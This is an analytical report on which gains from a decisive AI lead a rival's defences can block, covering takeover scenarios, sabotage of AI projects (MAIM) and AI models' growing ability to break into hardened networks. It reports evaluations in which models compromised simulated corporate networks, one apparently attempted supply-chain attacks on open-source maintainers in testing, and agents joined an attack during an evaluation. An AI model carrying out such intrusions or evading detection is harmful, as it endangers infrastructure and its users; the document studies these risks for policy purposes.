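# Which gains from a decisive AI lead a rival's defences can deny, and which they cannot

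## What a decisive AI lead is, and what it means to deny its gains

A decisive AI lead is a gap in AI capability so large that the state ahead might impose its will on the others. Most writers have the United States and China in mind, but much of the reasoning applies to any leader (the state ahead) and any rival (a state that is behind and must defend itself). The leader might break into the rival's networks, disarm its forces, sway its public or simply grow faster. Each of these gains has its own route, and a rival that cannot close the gap may still be able to block some of the routes, for example by patching software or hiding missiles. Strategists call this denial. The extent of denial matters to the rival because its independence may depend on it, and to the leader because a lead that yields little is a poor reason to take large risks.

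### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, "decisive strategic advantage", which *Superintelligence* (2014) defines as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Bostrom was writing about machines and the projects that build them, but later writers apply the phrase to states. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, because the holder may also have to be safe from any attack, present or future. It adds that the advantage is relative, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Whether a lead is decisive therefore depends partly on the defences a rival has built.

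Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* defines such an advantage as the ability, and the plausible political will, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. This narrower definition replaces "complete world domination", which is hard to test for. It includes will because many actors avoid risk or have moral or political constraints, and an advantage that its holder would never use can hardly count as decisive. In the early Cold War, for example, senior American officers argued for a preventive war on the Soviet Union at a time when, on Pimpale's account, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. The idea never got past a strategy exercise, and Eisenhower recoiled from the expected deaths. Bostrom separates the advantage from the willingness to use it, which is more useful for a study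 of defences because defences act on what the leader can do and affect its will only by changing the losses it expects from acting.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage from an overwhelming one. A state with a decisive advantage has a negligible chance of failing to get what it wants from any adversary. A state with an overwhelming advantage also gets it at negligible cost. The difference leaves considerable room for a defender who cannot win but can make the other side's victory costly.

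The most extreme AI lead would be one state alone possessing superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They write that such a state "might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs", because superintelligence would speed up all later military innovation and so turn one lead into many. They distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which the leader could subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence still stood, from a "strategic monopoly", in which the nuclear balance itself would be gone and the fate of rivals would depend on the leader's will.

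A modest lead could grow this large if AI took over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a system that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, which its developers then copy 10,000 times. Even if the copies together speed up AI development only tenfold, a decade of progress fits into a year. Suppose a rival is six months behind, and its speedup begins six months after the leader's. In those six months the leader makes five years of progress at the old pace, so the gap in capability becomes ten times as wide even though the rival is still only six months behind in time.

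That arithmetic assumes that the rival steals and copies nothing in the meantime, and that the speedup is sudden. Delaney doubts both assumptions. If takeoff is fairly slow, or if the laggard can keep stealing model weights (the trained parameters of an AI system), a large lead may never open. He also denies that superintelligence has a discrete threshold, so the size of the gap is what matters. An American project that reached superintelligence a week before a Chinese one would not bring American supremacy, and if Chinese systems always remain nearly as good, China is unlikely to lose its standing as a great power.

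Still, a smoothly widening gap can produce sudden gains. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, give the example of planning. Many military and logistical operations contain traps, moves that look attractive at first and turn out badly only several decisions later. Suppose that the leader's systems can reliably look eight decisions ahead and the rival's only five. Every trap whose cost shows at the sixth, seventh or eighth decision is then one that the leader can set and the rival cannot see. A small further improvement on the leader's side may open up a whole class of operations. The same paper describes "spiky" AI, extraordinary in a few narrow fields such as cyber security and ordinary elsewhere, so a state could be decisively ahead for one payoff and barely ahead for another. (For the moment, the authors note, few countries produce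 frontier models, though many groups are not far behind.)

Not everyone accepts that sole possession of superintelligence would give an overwhelming advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could thwart attempts to neutralise a nuclear deterrent, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others cited in the paper expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. The paper also reports an objection to both sides of this debate, that humans speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them.

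If that is right, there is little point in studying defences, but Pimpale offers a partial reply. An early superintelligence will probably reach technologies that people have already thought of before it reaches ones that nobody has conceived, and a state in a race has reason to use the earliest advantage that works. Weapons can be foreseen long before they exist, as when H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before they were built. Foreseeing a weapon is easier than building a defence against it, and the reply weakens the longer the leader stays ahead, but it still justifies examining the known gains one by one.

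### Five components of the gain

What the leader stands to gain has five components: cyber, military, economic, persuasive and scientific.

For the cyber component, Hendrycks and colleagues describe hackers who take over digital thermostats and make them cycle on and off every few minutes, until the power surges burn out transformers that can take years to replace. Their military examples include a missile defence good enough to stop a nuclear-armed adversary from striking back. In the economic component, AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, which turns capital into labour, so a country with more AI chips could outcompete one with more people. Pruet and colleagues cite modelling by the research group Epoch AI in which AI doubles world productivity in three years, or about 26 per cent a year. The result assumes that human-level AI needs a training run only 2,500 times larger than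 the largest so far, and nobody knows whether that is true.

The persuasive component covers large-scale deception and propaganda. Rendall and colleagues are most concerned about its use in a crisis, when it would reach officials who are already coping with huge streams of AI-generated data and have little time to decide. Pruet and colleagues illustrate the scientific component with a hypothetical example, without predicting timing. If by 2030 AI had made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster, then by 2040 the field would have made a century of progress. The United States plans twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last of them first went to sea, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years beyond what planners had expected it to reach by the end of that boat's life.

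The components add to one another. In the submarine case, a scientific gain becomes a military one as soon as someone builds the sensor. The components also arise in different places, which affects what a defence can reach. A cyberattack has to touch something the rival controls, while economic growth takes place inside the leader's own borders.

Systems in use in late 2026 already do some of this. Coding agents play a crucial role in AI engineering, which Rendall and colleagues see as arguably an early stage of AI speeding up its own development. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions.

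### Denial and punishment

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two ways of discouraging an attack in a 1959 monograph and again in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). *Beyond deterrence* (2023) summarises them as deterrence by punishment, which threatens the aggressor with losses far greater than anything it could hope to win, and deterrence by denial, which tries to make the attack itself fail. A shopkeeper relies on punishment if she puts up a notice that she prosecutes every thief, and on denial if she empties the till each evening and leaves it open so that anyone can see it is empty.

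Snyder also distinguished deterrence from defence. Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* quotes a passage in which he says that deterrence works on the enemy's intentions, while defence reduces the enemy's capability to do harm. Denial usually does both. A hardened network may deter the leader from attacking, and if it doesn't, the network is still hard to enter. When a threat of punishment fails, by contrast, the victim has already suffered the whole loss and must decide whether revenge is worth further losses.

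A formula that Yamashita takes from the political scientist Alexander George shows how the two work on an attacker's reasoning. Deterrence is likely to succeed when the attacker believes that

p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

where p is the probability that the defender retaliates, C the cost to the attacker, R the damage that the attacker expects to suffer, and B the benefit of a successful attack. Solved for p, the condition becomes p > B / (B + C + R). If the benefit is worth 10 and the cost and damage together come to 30, the attacker has to think retaliation more than 25 per cent likely before holding back. Suppose that better defences cut the benefit to 2 and change nothing else. The figure drops to about 6 per cent. A rival that has made itself a poor prize can therefore get by with threats that nobody finds very convincing.

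Threats of punishment are often unconvincing. Yamashita rates retaliation as generally unlikely for punishment and likely for denial, because a state hesitates to retaliate with hugely destructive weapons when doing so invites the same in return. The expected damage is high for punishment and low for denial. *State of Deterrence by Denial* (Gallagher, 2019) makes a similar point about American strategy, that adversaries may not believe in a punishment that would require the United States to escalate to nuclear weapons.

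Writers on denial describe different mechanisms. For Gallagher, denial affects the attacker's "estimate of the probability of gaining his objective". An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, focuses instead on reducing the size of the prize by making the target "indigestible", too difficult to take and hold. Both mechanisms apply to AI. Encryption that the leader cannot break lowers its chance of reading a message. If a power grid recovers within hours, the leader can still knock it out but gains little by doing so. Snyder, who was writing about armies holding territory, conceded that no absolutely sharp line divides denial from punishment (troops who hold a border also kill the people attacking it). The distinction is a little clearer when the defender is protecting a password or a water pump.

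### Sabotaging the project or reducing what it yields

Hendrycks and colleagues answer the danger of sole possession differently, with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, much as nuclear powers deter attack under mutual assured destruction. A worried state would begin by spying on its rival's AI project. It could then move to covert sabotage, for instance by having insiders tamper with training data or hackers degrade a training run. It could escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then to missile strikes on data centres, and as a last resort to threats against assets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues consider MAIM the default state of affairs because AI projects are so exposed. No one can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and an underground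 one could take three to five times as long to build, with total spending of several hundred billion. Delaney reduces the argument to three steps: China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence; China therefore attacks the American project; and the United States backs down rather than risk a world war.

In Snyder's terms, most of MAIM is itself denial, since sabotage makes the leader's bid fail, with punishment added at the highest levels of escalation. But MAIM stops the leader from getting the AI, whereas the denial examined here lets the leader build and keep it and limits what it can gain by using it, because the rival has secured its networks, hidden its missiles and made its officials hard to fool.

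To carry out MAIM, the rival must attack facilities in another state, possibly a nuclear-armed one, and it must pick a moment before the project is complete. Delaney points out that no clear red line marks that moment, and that the leader could enlarge its training runs in small steps so that none ever appears. A rival that instead strengthens its own grid does not have to attack anyone and can start at any time, but it must keep strengthening it because the grid will have to withstand each new generation of the leader's systems.

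The two approaches also conflict over vulnerability. MAIM works only while AI projects remain easy to sabotage, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend formal understandings against fortifying data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Denial of payoffs works better the less vulnerable the defender becomes. Whether a state can sensibly pursue both is part of a wider dispute over MAIM and resilience, the ability to absorb an attack and recover quickly. One clear attraction of sabotage is that, if it succeeds, it holds back all five components at once, including economic growth and scientific progress, whereas a patched network protects only against attacks on that network.

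## How to tell a gain that defence can deny from one it cannot

Whether a rival's defences can deny a gain depends on where the gain arises. A *coercive payoff* is a gain the leader obtains by entering, breaking, deceiving or threatening something the rival controls, as when the leader's agents copy a foreign ministry's files. The rival can defend against this, for example by patching its networks. A *positional payoff* arises inside the leader's own economy, laboratories or forces, which the rival's defences cannot reach, and it weakens the rival only by comparison. If the leader's economy doubles while the rival's stands still, the rival keeps everything it had, but its economy is half as large relative to the leader's as it was before.

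Lists of what AI might bring a state usually mix gains that a rival's defences can deny with gains that they cannot. Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) names "wonder weapons", devastating cyberattacks and influence operations. Pruet and colleagues sort AI's effects by the function of statecraft they change: projecting force, supplying the resources of national power, and understanding other states. Each group contains both kinds of gain. The lists are even vaguer for superintelligence, and *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the gains "notably amorphous". A rival may be able to prepare against a particular gain, but not against an amorphous one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats it as an open research question whether persuasion alone, or cyberattacks alone, would be enough for a decisive advantage.

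### The route test

A rival's defences can deny a gain if some step between the leader's AI and that gain depends on something the rival controls, such as a network, a cipher, a voter's attention or a missile's hiding place. The rival can harden, hide, move or duplicate that thing without the leader's permission. If there is no such step, only catching up, agreement or attack can change the outcome.

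The leader could use its AI to cause a blackout in the rival's country. The AI finds a flaw in some industrial software and writes a program to exploit it. The program enters a power company's network, reaches the controllers that run the substations and opens the circuit breakers. A region loses power, and the rival's government either gives in or loses some of its ability to fight. The AI finds the flaw and writes the program in the leader's own data centre, but every later step happens on the rival's equipment and in its institutions, so the rival can try to stop the attack at any of those steps.

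Growth looks quite different because it can happen entirely inside the leader's economy. AI systems take over the work of engineers and clerks, output rises, and the leader's firms spend the proceeds on more chips and robots, which raise output again. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative post from the research group Forethought, points out that a country could gain a decisive advantage this way without acting aggressively towards anyone or breaking any international norm.

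The test depends on what the rival controls, not where it is. A rival's missile submarine in mid-ocean is far outside its territory, but the rival still decides where it sails and how much noise it makes. The solar system's unclaimed resources, which Forethought considers as another way to outgrow the world, are also outside the leader's territory, but the rival controls none of them and so has nothing to defend. Control is also a matter of degree. A government that censors its press has more control over what voters see than one that does not, and a ministry that keeps its files on a foreign company's servers has less control over them than it may think.

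By this test, the rival controls much of the route to a gain in a war between nuclear powers. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. Patell and Guest likewise argue that the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level, which requires many demanding technical conditions to hold at once. Several of those conditions concern the rival's silos, submarines and launch orders.

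To deny positional payoffs, a rival needs something other than defences. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the think tank RAND, Mazarr proposes a strategy centred on resilience: protection of critical infrastructure, far better cyber security, training for the population, and plans for disaster recovery. He lists continued investment in AI, so as not to fall decisively behind, as a separate element. The separation makes sense under the route test, because a country could have all of those protections and still lose share of world output. To prevent that, it would have to catch up, perhaps by copying the leader's discoveries.

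An agreement could in principle limit any gain, including growth, but the leader would have to keep its promise after becoming much stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. An aggressive leader could feign restraint until its advantage was decisive, then break its word. Patell and Guest are more hopeful where the rival doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, because a modest reassurance may then be enough to stop it starting a preventive war. Talks have begun on a small scale. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the two governments plan to meet by November. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, their presidents agreed, though not in a written statement, that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. That kind of agreement does not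 limit growth or research.

The rival can still attack, and MAIM is the best-known version of this option. How tempting an attack is depends on how the gain arrives. In a simple two-state case, Pruet and colleagues reason that if AI's benefits arrive gradually, the state that is behind loses by attacking and can bear the consequences of waiting. If they arrive abruptly and bring decisive advantage, waiting may harm it more than a war would.

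### Taking, breaking and threatening

The economist Thomas Schelling's distinction between brute force and coercion helps to separate different kinds of coercive payoff. *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his *Arms and Influence* (1966), describes it as the difference between "taking what you want and making someone give it to you". Schelling uses "coercion" more narrowly than this report uses "coercive". If a leader steals a weapon design or wrecks a radar station, the payoff is coercive in this report's sense because the leader has acted on the rival, but Schelling would call the act brute force. In his sense, the leader coerces only when it uses the prospect of harm to change what the rival chooses to do.

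The leader can gain from coercion by taking, breaking or threatening. If it takes something, such as a file, a decoded message or a province, it gets the thing itself. If it breaks something, such as a power station or a missile, it gets nothing directly, but the rival can no longer use it. A threat works when the rival hands something over, or gives up a plan, to avoid damage that the leader has not yet done.

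Defence works most directly against attempts to take or destroy something because, as Schelling observes, opposing strengths can cancel each other, whereas pain and grief do not. If the leader threatens harm, the rival's own power to hurt does nothing to reduce the damage the rival would suffer, and helps only by making the leader less willing to act. Denial helps by reducing the damage the leader could do.

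Brute force can accomplish only what requires no cooperation from its target. In Schelling's example, a police officer can knock a man senseless, but to make him walk to jail the officer needs a hold that hurts until he complies. Similarly, a state with a decisive AI lead can black out a rival's capital by force, but it needs a threat to make the rival's parliament ratify a treaty or its engineers dismantle their own laboratories. A threat works only if the rival decides to comply. The rival can always refuse, although that is little comfort when refusal means ruin.

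A threat works only if the victim believes that giving in will spare it. If a rapidly strengthening leader cannot credibly promise restraint, it will also struggle to convince its rival that this demand is the last, and a rival that expects the demands to continue has less reason to meet the first.

Persuasion fits none of the three categories. A leader skilled at persuasion obtains the victim's collaboration without force or fear, because the victim comes to want what the leader wants. Persuasion therefore avoids the limit on brute force, and the victim may never notice anything to resist.

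The same attack can also harm a population and its government in different ways. Churchill worried in 1940 that bombing would make Londoners panic. In Schelling's account, the bombs were pure violence to Londoners, but to the government they were a cause of inefficiency, because they made people late for work or afraid to go. A blackout today would likewise hurt households and slow ministries and arms factories. Generators in hospitals would reduce the suffering, and generators at railway depots would reduce the military damage, so a defence could limit one kind of harm and fail to limit the other.

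Before nuclear weapons, an attacker usually had to defeat an army before it could do decisive harm to the people behind it. Schelling calls this military victory "the price of admission". Nuclear missiles removed that requirement, and a cyberattack on a water system may do the same on a smaller scale, because tanks at the border cannot protect the pumps from it. A rival may therefore be well defended against one kind of attack but still vulnerable to another.

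### Mixed cases

A rival can block some gains only at a late stage, and a new weapon is the clearest example. The leader may make the underlying discovery inside a data centre, where, Pruet and colleagues warn, it may be essentially impossible for outsiders to see. But the weapon must eventually defeat a target. A sensor that can detect submarines, for example, still has to pick out a particular hull in a noisy ocean, and the rival chooses the hull's coating, the boat's speed and the decoys around it. The rival can use these defences only if it learns, or guesses in time, what sort of weapon is coming.

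Conventional forces show the same split. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites Ding and Dafoe for the view that military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones. On this view, an AI lead turns into dominance only slowly, because building the drones takes time, and much of the gain is positional. The rival's air defences can shoot down drones that cross the border, but they don't affect how many the leader's factories produce.

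A rival can defend some kinds of secret better than others. Pruet and colleagues distinguish social secrets, such as what a cabinet said about its war plans, from technological secrets, which are knowledge about the physical world. Britain's signals intelligence agency, for example, discovered public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, and kept it private for years before it appeared in the open literature. Guarding files gives no lasting protection to a technological secret of this kind if the leader's AI can work it out afresh, because the leader never needs the files. Pruet and colleagues suggest that, in the extreme, AI might also infer what ministers said in private, without a spy or a leak. The rival controls some of the evidence for that inference, including the regular patterns in how its forces operate, so it could make the inference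 harder, but it would have to change those patterns as well as secure its files.

Even the leader's growth can depend on the rival, if the leader buys essential materials or machines from it. The rival could stop selling them, but that would be economic pressure rather than defence. Forethought thinks a country or trading bloc with more than half of world output could accept the temporary loss and still pull ahead.

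### Why the payoffs do not add up

One could score each payoff, subtract what defence denies and add up the rest. The values and percentages below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Payoff | Value to the leader | Share denied | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into networks | 15 | 80% | 3 |
| Threats to infrastructure | 15 | 70% | 4.5 |
| Reading communications | 10 | 90% | 1 |
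| Persuasion | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Military superiority | 20 | 30% | 14 |
| Growth | 30 | 0% | 30 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **57.5** |

The rival has denied at least half of the value in four of the six rows, but the leader still keeps 57.5 of the original 100 points. Growth accounts for 30 of those, which the leader would keep even if the rival's defences were perfect on every other row.

The sum treats the rows as independent, but growth helps fund the other gains, since a richer leader can buy more attacks and more missiles. If the extra spending lowered each of the other five denial rates by ten percentage points, the leader's total would rise to 64.5. However, wealth gives the leader less influence over a rival that can still retaliate. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed by 80,000 Hours, notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the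 United States has limited leverage over issues that Russia cares about enough to risk nuclear escalation. The value of growth to the leader therefore depends on how well the rival can deny the military gain, so a fixed score cannot capture it.

A percentage such as "80 per cent denied" is also ambiguous. It might mean that every intrusion yields a fifth of what it used to, or that four in five attempts fail and one in five still yields the full amount. If four in five fail, a leader that makes ten independent attempts has an 89 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Real attempts are rarely independent, because a fix that stops one often stops others like it, but AI agents may be cheap enough to run that the leader can make a great many attempts.

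Threats cause the most trouble for the sum, because a threat can work without the leader ever carrying it out. Let *q* be the chance that an attack gets through the rival's defences, *L* the loss if it does, and *c* the cost of giving in. A rival that believes the threat, trusts that compliance will end the matter and weighs only expected losses will give in when

*qL* > *c*

Suppose the loss would be 100 and defences stop nine attacks in ten, so that *q* is 0.1. The expected loss is then 10, and the rival gives in to any demand that would mean a smaller loss. To hold out against a demand that would mean a loss of 5, it would have to stop more than 95 per cent of attacks. MIRI says that denial may lack force unless it makes failure almost certain. The formula supports a milder conclusion. Denial here makes a worthwhile difference by cutting the largest concession the leader can extract from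 100 to 10, but the leader can still obtain smaller concessions.

The same logic can protect the rival. Winter-Levy points out that a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so one boat that escapes a first strike is probably enough to deny the attacker any meaningful victory. A leader that could destroy nine-tenths of the rival's missiles might still not dare to attack.

A total is therefore a poor guide to what the leader could do, and each payoff needs to be considered separately. The table below gives the route to each payoff and the point where a defence could act. Judging whether a defence would succeed there requires looking at the evidence for that payoff.

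| Payoff | Kind | Route from the leader's AI to the gain | Where defence could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into networks | Coercive | AI finds a flaw, enters a system and copies or alters its data | Software, accounts and machines that the rival runs |
| Disabling power, water and transport | Coercive | An attack reaches the controllers of physical equipment and stops a service | Controllers, their links to other networks, backup supplies and repair |
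| Reading encrypted communications | Mostly coercive | AI finds a weakness in a cipher, or takes messages from a device before encryption | Choice of cipher, security of devices, what officials put in messages |
| Swaying the public and officials | Coercive | AI produces messages, channels carry them, and people change a vote or a decision | Channels, people's attention, procedures for making decisions |
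| Winning a conventional war | Mixed | AI improves the leader's planning and arms production, and its forces then fight the rival's | The rival's forces, terrain and supplies |
| Disarming a nuclear-armed rival | Coercive | The leader destroys hidden weapons, blocks launch orders or intercepts missiles in flight | Hiding places, communications, number and variety of weapons |
| Fielding unforeseen weapons | Mixed | The leader makes a discovery, builds a weapon and uses it on a target | The target, once the rival knows or guesses what is coming |
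| Growing faster | Positional | AI does more of the work, and the leader reinvests the output | No point within the rival's own defences |

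## Breaking into a rival's computer networks

A state that breaks into a rival's networks can read its secrets, copy its technology and leave a hidden way back in. A leader in AI may have little to learn from the rival's AI laboratories, but it can still steal weapon designs, negotiating positions and plans for the rival's forces. Hidden access is useful for longer than a single theft. An intruder that stays in a ministry's network for a year can read its mail every day, and in a crisis it could alter or wipe the files. Causing physical damage through that access is a further, harder step.

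Cyber methods are better suited to spying than to fighting. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, point out that a cyberattack in support of a battle has to work predictably, at a set time and often more than once. The thieves who took personnel files from the US Office of Personnel Management, in a breach that came to light in 2015, needed to succeed only once. A rival must therefore stop nearly every attempt, or make sure that a successful one yields little, to deny the leader the gains from spying.

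A rival can stop an intrusion at several stages. An intruder has to find a way in, gain wider permissions, move between machines until it reaches something valuable, and carry the data out before anyone notices. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Two were attacks on public-facing applications and on remote services. The other two were phishing, in which a message tricks someone into giving access, and the misuse of valid accounts, neither of which requires a flaw in the software.

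### What AI systems can now break into

Much of the public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds simulated company networks and sets AI models to attack them. One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

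AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task the best models complete 80 per cent of the time was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Over a year, doubling every 8 months multiplies the length by almost 3, and doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by almost 6.

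These figures are rough. The longest task in the set takes 12 hours, only six take 8 hours or more, and the newest models solve nearly all of them. AISI timed human experts on little more than a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. It also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text that a model processes), which makes models easier to compare but understates what a state with plenty of computing power could do.

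The flaws in simulated networks are planted. Real software is a harder test, and the models have improved quickly there too. Micah Steffenson works on protecting infrastructure at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. Steffenson's *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* relays Anthropic's announcement that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

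OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cyber security if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, and in September it gave Astra the rating.

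Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra took 29 hours to break into a hardened browser. Investigators then found that the copy under test lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that release. In tests by Irregular, an outside security company, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

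Astra improved much less at avoiding detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 52 per cent on evasion exercises, against 51 per cent for the earlier model, and records no successful attack on a fully hardened target. For espionage, avoiding detection may matter more than the number of flaws found, because intruders who are noticed usually lose access and expose their tools.

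In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a much harder network that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has strong security controls and no planted route for an attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took control of the network in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 of its own, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that people had spent five months designing, building and securing the network.

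The models had several advantages that a real attacker might lack. AISI had switched off their safeguards against misuse, and a configuration error let them start further inside the network than AISI had intended, although without any passwords. One standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. Automated security software was running, but nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the NCSC, who cautioned that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, but also thought that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

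A team that watches the network could make a large difference, because a long attack gives it many chances to notice something. Suppose that an attack takes 32 steps, as in The Last Ones, and that defenders have an independent 10 per cent chance of noticing each one. The intruder then has only about a 3 per cent chance (0.9³²) of finishing unseen. But a hundred attempts, at the price of a typical Zero Energy run, would cost only about $17,000 and would give a 97 per cent chance of at least one unseen success. The rival therefore has to use what it learns from the attempts it catches to make later ones harder.

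### The race to find flaws

The rival can use AI to find and repair flaws in its own systems before the leader exploits them. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws, of which the leader's AI finds 600 and the rival's finds 500. If the two search independently, the rival finds and repairs half of the leader's 600, leaving 300 unrepaired. That number would fall to 100 if the leader had also found every flaw the rival found, and rise to 500 if the two sets overlapped as little as possible.

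One flaw may be enough to get in, so patching alone does not deny entry in any of these cases. How far the rival would have to improve depends on how many of the same flaws both sides find. If both find the easiest flaws first, the rival only has to match the leader's 60 per cent to leave the leader with no usable flaws. If they search independently, matching the leader still leaves 240 usable flaws, and the rival would have to find more than 99.8 per cent of all flaws to bring the expected number below one.

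Evidence from before current AI models suggests that different parties can find largely different flaws. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined more than 200 attack tools that exploited secret flaws. It estimated that outsiders discover only about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in such a stockpile within a year. AI models may find more of the same flaws as each other, because they are trained on much the same code and search much faster than people.

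The leader can also keep searching for flaws. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, argue that when ideas are easy to test, it can make sense for a state to make an enormous number of attempts, since it needs only one success. The rival can search its own systems in the same way, and it has the advantage of the source code for much of the software it writes. But its task is harder, because it has to find every flaw that matters.

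Finding a flaw is also quicker than removing it from every machine. If the rival has installed repairs for only 400 of the 500 flaws it has found, the leader can use 360 in the independent case, not 300. A published repair can help the attacker for a while, because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows where the flaw was. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days, and to disconnect old systems they can no longer patch or monitor. Either may be very hard for a hospital or a railway.

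### Whether more searching helps attack or defence

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe used simple models of ground invasions and of attacks through software flaws to study who benefits when both sides invest more. In both models, growing investment favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender once it is high enough. In the software model, the attacker mostly finds flaws the defender has missed when both sides search a little, but when both search very thoroughly, they find the same flaws and the defender repairs them.

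The table applies this idea to the system with 1,000 flaws. The leader searches twice as hard as the rival, so it has two independent chances to find each flaw, while the rival has one.

| Share the rival finds and repairs | Share the leader finds | Flaws the leader knows and the rival has not repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 171 |
| 50% | 75% | 375 |
| 90% | 99% | 99 |
| 99% | 99.99% | 10 |

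More searching at first makes the rival less safe, even though it is repairing more flaws than before. Later the rival becomes safer, and the leader's extra effort stops mattering much. By the last row, both sides know nearly all the flaws, and the only ones still open are those the rival has missed. A rival with enough computing power to reach that point would not have to catch up with the leader.

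That conclusion holds only if the rival's AI can find every flaw. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 are too subtle for the rival's models to find, however long they run, but not for the leader's. The number of flaws the leader can exploit then never falls much below 50. A decisive AI lead could well be a gap of this kind, which the rival cannot close by searching more.

The evidence from 2026 fits the early, attack-favouring phase better than the later one. Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws in some of the world's most closely examined software, which suggests that earlier searches had missed a great deal. Months later, Astra was still finding unknown flaws in a hardened operating system. If defence were gaining, each new model should find fewer flaws in programs that earlier models had already searched, but nothing published so far clearly shows that.

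Reports of attacks support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. AI-assisted attacks have recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that there were more cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months. LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'* reports his claim without any figures, and better detection could also raise such a count. However, Astra failed against Irregular's fully hardened targets, which suggests that defence already wins on some systems, at least against the models of 2026.

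### Who gets the better flaw-finder

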